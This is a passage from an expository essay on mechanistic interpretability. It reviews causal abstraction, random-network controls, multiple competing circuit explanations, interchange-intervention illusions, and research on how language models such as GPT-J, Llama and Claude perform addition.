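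David Chalmers replied that this labelling covers only the one run that happened. A computer running the program would have gone through other states if its input had been different, but nothing ensures that the rock would have done so too. His second requirement, as Geiger, Harding and Icard describe it, is that the program's state must have several components, each corresponding to its own part of the object, so a single list of temperatures isn't enough.

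Causal abstraction seems to meet both demands, but it isn't enough to show that an algorithm correctly describes a network. Swaps apply Woodward's what-if test inside the network by testing what it would do with other intermediate values, and each variable has its own neurons or coordinates. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, if the alignment map may be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task is a distributed abstraction of every network that solves it, at least for swaps that use values from real inputs.

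| Assumption | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
| We could number all possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on | True of texts and digital images |
| Different inputs produce different activations in every layer | Almost certain for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding |
| In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output | Seems to hold in practice, with known exceptions in theory |
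| The network has enough neurons, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables, and at least one to spare in each layer | Likely, because networks are large and the algorithms are small |
| The network solves the task | Usual when people ask how it does so |

The proof works because the map can contain the algorithm. Suppose we want a network that adds $b$ and $c$ first to look as if it starts with $a$ and $b$. Its activations still determine the whole input, so a complicated enough map can recover the input, compute $a+b$ and put the result in a coordinate. After a swap, we have to convert the coordinates back into activations. They may combine $S = 9$ from one input with everything else from another. Because no real input would produce this combination, we can match it with any activations from which the rest of the network outputs 12, and the third assumption guarantees that some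 exist. Doing this for every combination gives a perfect IIA, but the map is little more than an enormous lookup table. Sutter and colleagues call it an extreme form of overfitting.

### A perfect score for a random network

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether maps that exist in theory can be found in practice. They ran DAS with three kinds of map: the neurons as they are, rotations, and reversible neural networks, which can bend and stretch the space of activations. On the task with two pairs of objects, the algorithm matched a small network well under rotations in the early layers, but much less well in the third. With reversible networks, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. A researcher using rotations might have concluded that the verdicts are represented in the early layers, but that conclusion depends on the choice of map.

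They then tested networks with random weights, which can't do the task. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% from guessing.

The result for language models was more extreme. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm finds which of the two names is repeated in the second sentence and outputs the other. Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 31 million to 410 million weights. With a non-linear map, IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. These models don't solve the task, so the match with the algorithm must have come from the map. They also violate the theorem's last assumption, so the proof doesn't cover this result.

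Training reduced how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached that score only as training proceeded. Rotations came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly tracked its accuracy on the task. This suggests that training had put the relevant information into a simpler form, but Sutter and colleagues admit they can't turn that intuition into a formal argument for trusting rotations.

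The non-linear representation dilemma concerns which maps researchers should permit between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. If they permit only linear maps, such as rotations, they may miss variables that the network stores in some other form. But a perfect score is not evidence that the network implements the algorithm if every map is permitted. Researchers who use probes had the same argument about how complex a probe may be, and never settled it.

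### Linear maps

Most researchers who use DAS stay with linear maps. This avoids the theorem, because the maps in its proof are far from linear, but we still need an independent reason to think that linear maps are the right ones.

There is a fairly good reason to focus on information in linear form. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that people in both neuroscience and machine learning assume later parts of a system can easily use such information. Apart from some rescaling, the attention and MLP steps of a transformer both begin with a linear operation, so a later layer can pick out the combination $0.6\,n_1 + 0.8\,n_2$ directly but would need several more steps to undo a complicated code.

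Networks can also use non-linear codes, however. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the networks stored each symbol as the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence as the vector's size. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly in this way. This is only weak evidence for using linear maps on such models, because most researchers have looked with linear tools. A linear map may also learn part of the task itself, since in the experiments of Sutter and colleagues one sometimes had a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy on the task.

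### New inputs and good explanations

A map that works like a lookup table will fail on inputs it hasn't stored. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, IIA was low. Their earlier perfect scores also came from new sentences, but those sentences used familiar names. Testing on held-out examples is therefore not enough. The test also has to include inputs that differ from the training examples in a way that shouldn't matter to the algorithm.

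The theorem still holds, because the map in its proof covers every possible input, including every name, and so would pass any such test. But nobody can write down that map, and a search that uses only a few thousand examples is unlikely to find it. If a map found with one set of names still works with others, the best explanation is that it captures something the network really uses. Researchers can therefore use new inputs to tell useful maps from useless ones.

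Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and conclude that, in a minimal sense, a network does implement every algorithm for a task it solves. They deny that this is a disaster, because a network can implement an algorithm without being explained by it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with another circuit for comparing two pairs of objects. It computes whether the first pair matches and what the final answer is, but never whether the second pair matches. We can still work that out from the other two values. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is yes, the second pair must match too. By their definition, this circuit implements the algorithm that checks both pairs, although setting the result for the first pair by hand requires rewriting two of the circuit's equations at once. Many people would say the circuit doesn't really work that way. The three authors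 think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation.

Geiger, Harding and Icard think a good explanation has to predict what a system will do in new cases, after further training, and on tasks that nobody has fully specified. If a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces, and we explain this by the three-step algorithm, we should expect the child to manage up and down arrows once they can tell the two directions apart. If they can't, the explanation was wrong or too broad. Similarly, if we explain a language model's ability to judge whether a price lies between two others by saying that it compares numbers, the explanation should still hold when the prices are in Turkish lira. They cite a study by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on such variants.

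This is the most convincing reply, because it explains why the theorem's maps are useless and doesn't have to ban them. Its drawback is that a perfect IIA no longer settles whether an algorithm explains a network, and the answer can depend on which new cases someone cares about. Geiger, Harding and Icard also overstate how hard the bad maps are to find. They write that Sutter and colleagues couldn't learn them even with multi-layered reversible networks. That was true of only one of the three algorithms tested on pairs of objects, the one that copies the first object and computes the answer from there. The search succeeded for the other two and for the sentences about Juana and Kristi.

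### Matching the steps as well as the results

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) restates the theory in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine. It describes a distributed abstraction as an invertible recoding of the network followed by a constructive abstraction of the recoded version. This makes the definition more precise but doesn't limit how complicated the recoding can be, so the theorem still applies.

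Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter kind of abstraction, called mechanism-level abstraction. The usual definition requires the algorithm and the network to end up in matching states after matching interventions. The stricter one also requires each equation of the algorithm to correspond to a particular part of the network. For deterministic models such as neural networks, they prove that a constructive abstraction has this property exactly when its sets of neurons meet a condition that depends only on the wiring. In the addition example, the output depends directly on $S$ and $c$, so every path from the neurons for $a$ or $b$ to the output must pass through neurons for $S$ or $c$.

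The extra condition seems to rule out the construction Sutter and colleagues use in their proof. In that construction, the spare coordinates of each layer carry information about everything computed so far, which gives $a$ a path to the output that bypasses $S$. Other unwanted maps might still satisfy the condition. It would probably also reject many legitimate descriptions, because the sum a transformer builds up from layer to layer still includes the original input. Geiger, Lu and colleagues had counted it as an advantage of constructive abstraction that the algorithm can have far fewer connections than the network. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether most useful abstractions meet their stricter standard, and whether we should expect good ones to.

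## Ruling out artefacts and rival explanations

A perfect score on an interpretability test can come from the method instead of the network, as Sutter and colleagues showed by matching an algorithm to networks with random weights. Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches have similar weaknesses. Before accepting an explanation, we need to know whether the method works on systems people already understand, and whether other explanations fit equally well. We also need to know whether a network that has learned nothing gives the same result, and whether the result holds under reasonable changes to the analysis.

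### Trying the method on a known system

Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined how biologists would study a broken radio if they knew only that it should play music. They would buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One researcher would find that the music stops without a long metal object and name it the Most Important Component. Another would find radios that play without it but need a piece of graphite, the Really Important Component. A third would discover a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. The two objects are evidently aerials, and the switch changes the waveband. Lazebnik thought such a catalogue of parts would help biologists replace a burnt component. It would not help them fix a radio whose parts are intact but badly tuned, because tuning doesn't show in a part's appearance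 or connections.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, actually tried something similar with the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely, from single transistors up to the registers that hold numbers and the unit that adds them. Using an exact simulation of its 3,510 transistors, Jonas and Kording ran the start of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and analysed the activity with standard tools from neuroscience.

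The first experiment in "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" damaged a chip's transistors one at a time, by fixing each in the "on" state, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. For 1,565 transistors the damage made no difference, for 1,560 it stopped all three games, and for 186 it stopped only one. Those 186 transistors perform simple functions, such as part of an addition, and are not specialised for a game such as Donkey Kong. Their importance to one game is therefore little guide to what they do.

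Jonas and Kording also recorded when each transistor switched on. For a few transistors, how often this happened depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though the five examples in the paper are not directly related to brightness. Researchers who label a neuron in a language model by the texts that activate it can similarly mistake a correlation for the neuron's function.

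Some of the results were correct. A statistical test for which regions of the chip influence which others correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. But none of the methods revealed how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out. More data wouldn't have helped, because Jonas and Kording already had a complete record.

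"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that its analysis would have gone better with experiments that isolate a single computation, and with a theory of what to look for. Someone who suspects that a chip contains adders can search for them. AI researchers can follow both suggestions more easily than neuroscientists, because they can write prompts that require only one operation, and can test a proposed algorithm by swapping activations. They can also build a small network by hand and check whether a method recovers the algorithm they put in. If it doesn't, they have good reason to distrust the method, though a method that works on a small network may still fail on a large one.

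### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

A method can find a correct explanation and still leave us unable to tell it from incorrect ones. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation passes the field's usual tests, a property they call identifiability. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either is true.

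The network is so small that Méloux and colleagues could try every circuit instead of searching for a good one. They deleted neurons and connections in all possible combinations and kept the circuits that still computed XOR without error. There were 85. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that always agreed with the activations. On average, a circuit had 535.8 such readings, which makes

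$$85 \times 535.8 \approx 45{,}543$$

explanations of six neurons. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that might hold the intermediate values. They found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. With two neurons per layer, the medians were 38 interpreted circuits and 8 mappings. With five, they were 910,000 and 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. The numbers fell when Méloux and colleagues trained networks on up to four logic gates in parallel, though adding more gates made no clear difference.

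Language models differ from these networks in ways that might matter. They use the same neurons for a huge number of tasks, which could leave less room for alternative explanations. XOR also has only four inputs, so an explanation has few cases to get right. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would.

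### Too little evidence or too many mechanisms

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives two reasons why several explanations can fit. The first is underspecification, in which the evidence is too weak to separate them. For instance, many different probes may fit the same few hundred examples and then disagree about new ones. Researchers can reduce this problem by allowing only simple probes. The second is overdetermination, in which the network contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour.

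Suppose a network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. To test a circuit, we set every neuron outside it to zero. The table compares the full network with three candidate circuits. In the last two columns we also intervene on one neuron. This intervention has no effect on a circuit that leaves that neuron out.

| | $X=0$ | $X=1$ | $X=0$, set $A$ to 1 | $X=0$, set $B$ to 1 |
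|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with $A$ only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with $B$ only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits are perfect on ordinary inputs. Choosing the smallest circuit would rule out the only complete one and leave a tie between the other two, because $A$ and $B$ play identical roles. The interventions identify the complete circuit, but in a large network it is harder to know which interventions to try, since a second pathway may be active only for some inputs.

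This makes the XOR result a little less alarming. Some of the 85 circuits may be real, redundant mechanisms in the network, in which case they would be incomplete descriptions rather than false ones. But redundancy can't explain why a single circuit can be read as hundreds of different sets of logic gates.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses identified places in its brain where activity apparently predicted the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. With a 5% threshold, a thousand tests produce about 50 false positives even when there is no real effect.

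*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an explanation of a network can go wrong, only the first of which resembles the dead salmon case.

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A result appears by luck among many tests, or changes with the random seed | Correct for the number of tests and report the uncertainty |
| Misspecification | Even the best algorithm on the researcher's list matches the network poorly | Report how much the explanation fails to account for |
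| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible circuits compute XOR perfectly | Find interventions that separate them, or report them all |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | A probe reads a film review's sentiment from the activations, and the researcher concludes that the network computes it | Compare with random networks, or make a narrower claim |

A network with random weights is AI's version of the dead fish. The researcher makes $B$ randomised copies of the network, runs the whole analysis on each, and counts the number $k$ that score at least as well as the trained network. The probability of doing this well by chance is then estimated as

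$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

Twenty copies are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold if none of them matches the trained network, because $p$ is then $1/21$, or about 0.048.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes. In the language model BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive or negative did much better than guessing in every layer, but the test could not distinguish them in any layer from probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information. Much of it is already present in the vectors for individual words and survives passing through random layers.

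Another experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's representations of their names. This time the researchers kept the learned token vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location ($R^2 \approx 0.45$). Random layers reduced this to about 38%, but the final layers of the trained model did clearly better than random ones. Training had therefore added geographic information to the layers as well as the vectors. Randomising the whole model couldn't have separated these two effects, so the choice of control depends on what the researcher wants to attribute to training.

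### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used the same kind of control for sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then gave another language model passages that activated a feature and asked it to describe the feature. To score the description, they marked words in new passages and asked the language model to judge from the description which passages had the right words marked.

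In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions had similar scores. Features from another control, which gave a word a new random vector each time it appeared, scored close to chance, so the descriptions for the random models must have captured something real. Heap and colleagues found that the random models' features tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer. The trained model's features responded to a wider range of tokens in its later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features.

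A description such as "active on the word 'river'" can be accurate for both trained and random models. A high score therefore shows only that the description fits, and researchers who report only an average score for their descriptions have not yet shown that they found anything the model learned. The study doesn't show that features in trained models are meaningless, and in the smallest models the random versions did score noticeably lower.

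### Interventions that create an effect

An intervention on part of a layer can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes an illusion that a small example makes clear. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first has an activation of 1 for prompt P and −1 for prompt Q, but no later layer uses it. The second has an activation of 0 for both prompts, but an activation of 1 would make the model give P's answer. The model doesn't use this layer to tell the prompts apart, so replacing both activations for Q with those for P doesn't change the output.

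Now suppose we replace only the part of the activations along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, as distributed alignment search might:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_Q + (v \cdot h_P - v \cdot h_Q)\,v = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1).$$

The second neuron is now at 1, and the model gives P's answer. The swap combined a neuron that differs between the prompts but has no influence on the output with one that influences the output but never differs between the prompts. This activated a normally dormant pathway. Distributed alignment search is prone to this because it looks for any direction that changes the output as desired.

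Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. It seemed to encode the positions of the names, but it lay in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction elsewhere that does carry this information, and confirmed this with further experiments on how the model uses that direction. They think swaps are safer in the vector that passes from layer to layer than inside an MLP.

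The same illusion may explain a puzzle about editing facts. Researchers can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by changing the weights of one layer, even a layer where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. According to Makelov and colleagues, such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, so its success doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. One of their arguments, as Méloux and colleagues summarise it, was that explanations from distributed alignment search still let people predict and manipulate the model. That is a fair defence of using the method to change the model's answers, but it doesn't support the claim Makelov and colleagues had questioned, that the model normally computes the answer in that place.

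### Two analysts, two conclusions

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. If a provider uses a circuit as evidence, a second competent analyst should reach a compatible conclusion about the same model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 small with the same task of choosing the right name, varying seven choices an analyst has to make. Every option came from published software. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement of whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed.

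Two analyses picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, that the circuit was distributed and lay in the early layers, accounted for 41% of the results. The next most common, that it was sparse and lay in the late layers, accounted for 28%. The table shows how much disagreement remained when all analysts made one of the choices the same way.

| Choice held fixed | What it determines | Remaining disagreement |
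|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | How to score a circuit | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | What replaces activations outside the circuit | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | How to rank connections by importance | 70.2% |
| Threshold | How well a circuit must score | 70.7% |
| Corruption | How to alter the sentences used for comparison | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | Which sentence templates to use | 72.3% |
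| Random seed | Which sentences to sample | 73.1% |

Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the metrics measure different things. One measures whether a circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, and another measures whether the behaviour suffers without it. In the network with neurons $A$ and $B$, the circuit with only $A$ is sufficient, but removing it doesn't affect the behaviour. This explains only part of the disagreement, since most of it remains when everyone uses the same metric.

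Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and looked only at whether they lay in early, middle or late layers, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The circuits found by the search therefore agree in location more than random ones do, but analysts would still disagree about the location more than a quarter of the time. The circuits also weren't different versions of one computation, since two circuits got the same sentences right hardly more often than chance would predict.

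The study covers one small model and one task, and a planned replication on a second model had not yet been run when the study appeared. More than half of the 15,840 analyses produced no circuit that met the threshold, and one metric accounts for 52% of the remaining results. A specialist might also reject some of the published options as poor practice. The 73.2% figure therefore isn't a general error rate for circuit research, but the study does show that a single circuit from a single set of analysis choices is weak evidence about where a behaviour is located.

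### When several explanations are harmless

A pragmatist might not mind several explanations, as long as each one predicts what the network does or helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe a moving object in different terms but make identical predictions. Similarly, if changing one direction in a chatbot's activations reliably stops it from swearing, its developers may not care whether the chatbot normally uses that direction.

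This reply fails for claims about the learned mechanism because an explanation can match a model's outputs without matching its intermediate steps (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

The reply also fails when people extend an explanation to new inputs, because two circuits may agree only on the tested prompts, whereas the two versions of mechanics agree everywhere. It fails for claims that something is absent, too. In the network with two pathways, an engineer who accepts the explanation "the output depends on $A$" would expect to remove the behaviour by switching off $A$, but $B$ would still produce it. Anyone who claims to have removed a dangerous ability from a model therefore has to rule out a second pathway.

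Researchers need controls even when they only care whether an explanation is useful, because an explanation that seems useful may do no better than one from a random network.

### A checklist for explanations of a network

1. State which model and inputs the explanation covers, and whether it concerns what the activations contain, what the network uses, or the steps it follows.
2. Try the method on a network whose algorithm people already know.
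3. Run the same analysis on randomised networks, leaving intact whatever the claim doesn't credit to training.
4. Name at least one rival explanation, and find an intervention for which the two predict different outputs. If several explanations survive, report all of them.
5. After swapping part of a layer's activations, swap the whole layer too. If only the partial swap has an effect, suspect a dormant pathway.
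6. Repeat the analysis with other defensible settings, and report how often the conclusion changes and how often the search finds nothing.
7. Report how much of the network's behaviour the explanation fails to predict.

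## Worked case: how language models add numbers

Addition is a good case for comparing explanations of a network because the right answers are known and many procedures produce them. Researchers have studied addition in tiny networks and in commercial language models, and their explanations sound incompatible. Some researchers describe a process like rotating a clock hand, while others describe a collection of rules of thumb.

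### Adding on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small transformers trained only on modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a limit. Beckmann and Queloz give the limit as 113, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The networks showed grokking, which means they first memorised examples and only later learned to solve new ones. Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights and activations that the networks carried out addition as rotation, then checked this by removing parts of the computation.

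A clock does the same with a limit of 12. In an example from Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, the position of 1. The network stores each number as a point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ on a circle, and it can add two angles by multiplying coordinates:

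$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

With 10 at (0.5, −0.87) and 3 at (0, 1), the result is (0.87, 0.5), the point at 30°.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angle from this point. With 113 numbers on the circle, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. So the network repeats the calculation on circles where each step of one number covers a different fraction of a turn. When that fraction is 40/113, for example, the neighbours score −0.61. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight such fractions.

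### Clock or pizza?

Zhong and colleagues trained similar networks with a limit of 59 and found that some used another method. In these networks, the attention step gave every token the same fixed weight, which made it hard to multiply the coordinates, so the networks averaged the two points instead. On the clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, half of 30°. The numbers 11 and 2 also add up to 1, and their midpoint is in the same direction but further out. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which slice of the "pizza" contains the midpoint.

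This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, though their sums are different. A pizza network should therefore be less confident when two numbers are nearly opposite, and the networks with fixed attention were. When the researchers kept only one of a network's circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its output scores and the clock formula explained 75%. Both kinds of network could reach perfect accuracy. Many networks fitted neither description, and only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles.

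Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two algorithms. They analysed 703 trained networks, as well as a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both published networks, the inputs to the neurons formed the same disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, doesn't arise naturally in practice. But two networks can have the same disc and still differ in how their output scores depend on the distance between the numbers, and that difference was a large part of the original evidence for two algorithms.

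Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that all these networks follow a single, more abstract scheme, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The networks compute several partial answers and output the number that fits them all. For instance, 1 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and by 4. Whether two networks "use the same algorithm" thus depends partly on how much detail the description includes.

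### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) looked for something similar in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned arithmetic from general text. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, these models were right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time.

Ordinary sums don't start again at a limit, so a model also needs some measure of size. Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated the activations for a number $a$ by a combination of nine quantities: $a$ itself, and

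$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

A circle stretched along a line is a helix, like a coiled spring. The circle with $T = 10$ represents the last digit. On it, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is 180° after subtracting a full turn, the position of 5. On the circle with $T = 100$, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum of 342° is the position of 95.

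To test the helix, researchers gave GPT-J a sum with a different first number, then replaced that number's activations with the helix's approximation of the original number's activations. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, about 86% of the 8.34 increase from using the real activations. A general-purpose summary that also used nine quantities raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order didn't work, so the nine adjustable quantities alone don't explain the result.

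In GPT-J, attention steps copy the two helices to the last position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The model could solve 80% of the problems with only 1% of the neurons kept. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with formulas based on the helix, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

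The researchers couldn't isolate the step that performs the addition, in which the neurons turn the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a+b$. They suspect that this step uses the trigonometric identities, but say the clock may be only one of several methods in the same model. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama than in the other two models.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), and concluded that these models use no general algorithm for arithmetic. To find the components that matter, they replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from another problem. The resulting circuit achieved 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer on problems the model could solve. Within the circuit, about 200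 neurons per layer were enough.

Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Together, such rules can produce an exact answer. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 88 to 97, another raises those of odd numbers, and a third raises those of multiples of five. None of them identifies the answer to 36 + 59 alone, but 95 is the only number whose score all three raise.

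Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons with at least one rule. But they had drawn up the list of rules by looking at the neurons and counted an overlap of 60% as a match, so this figure is weak evidence of how closely the neurons follow the rules. Interventions provide better evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that rule covers, and by less on other problems. The drop on the covered problems wasn't larger partly because other rules also supported the right answer.

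The model's mistakes are harder to explain. More neurons were relevant to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker, and the study doesn't establish why.

### 36 + 59 in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a single sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement model with up to 30 million learned features in place of the MLP neurons, and drew a graph of which features influenced which.

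For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other determines the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year of publication, the model in effect added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the last-digit path's function matches its label, even in a context the researchers hadn't designed for it.

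It is harder to say how much of the model's addition the graph explains. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even their successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best replacement for a smaller model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time. The method also takes attention patterns as given, and it is still unknown how Claude recognises that a citation calls for addition.

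### Do the explanations conflict?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides researchers into two camps, one finding that language models add using algorithms and the other finding that they use heuristics. But the two camps' explanations of how models compute 36 + 59 have a lot in common.

| Explanation | Last digit | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Helix | Angles add up to the position of 5 on a circle of ten | A line and a circle of a hundred |
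| Heuristics | Neurons that respond to remainders, such as whether a number is even | Neurons that respond to ranges |
| Trace of Claude | A feature for 6 + 9 | A feature for sums near 92 |

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) showed how neurons and circles are related in Llama 3.1 8B. By swapping activations, they found that the model combines the two numbers in the MLP of layer 18. Only 28 of that MLP's neurons, about 0.2%, do most of this computation. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the MLP reduced it only to 86%.

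These neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to a circle with the same period. A single neuron looks like a heuristic; one, for example, is active when an even number and an odd number make an odd sum. Each neuron also pushes the activations in some direction on its group's circle, and the group's pushes add up to the position of the answer. So in this layer, the heuristics describe single neurons, and the rotation describes what a group of them computes.

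Llama uses the same neurons for dates. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from "6+8=" into other questions about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying activations from the August question into sums made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. This is strong evidence for a shared mechanism, because a rule that applied only to written sums wouldn't transfer this way.

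The 28 neurons are only a partial explanation, since the 86% figure depends on every other layer working normally. Most of the extra errors came from sums of two large numbers, perhaps because the researchers missed neurons with long periods. The researchers had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal to change the model's answers by moving positions on the circles. They didn't study how the model converts 14 to February, and they warn that other models may work differently.

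A model can follow a sound algorithm and still make mistakes if its intermediate values are imprecise, although Nikankin and colleagues regard imperfect accuracy as a sign that the models lack a real algorithm. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers imprecise intermediate values as an explanation for errors in longer sums. In the study, Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers and wrote the answer from left to right, so it needed each carry before it had written the digits to the right.

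One of their examples is 123 + 392 + 136. The tens digits add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the amount flowing into the hundreds column is

$$1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51,$$

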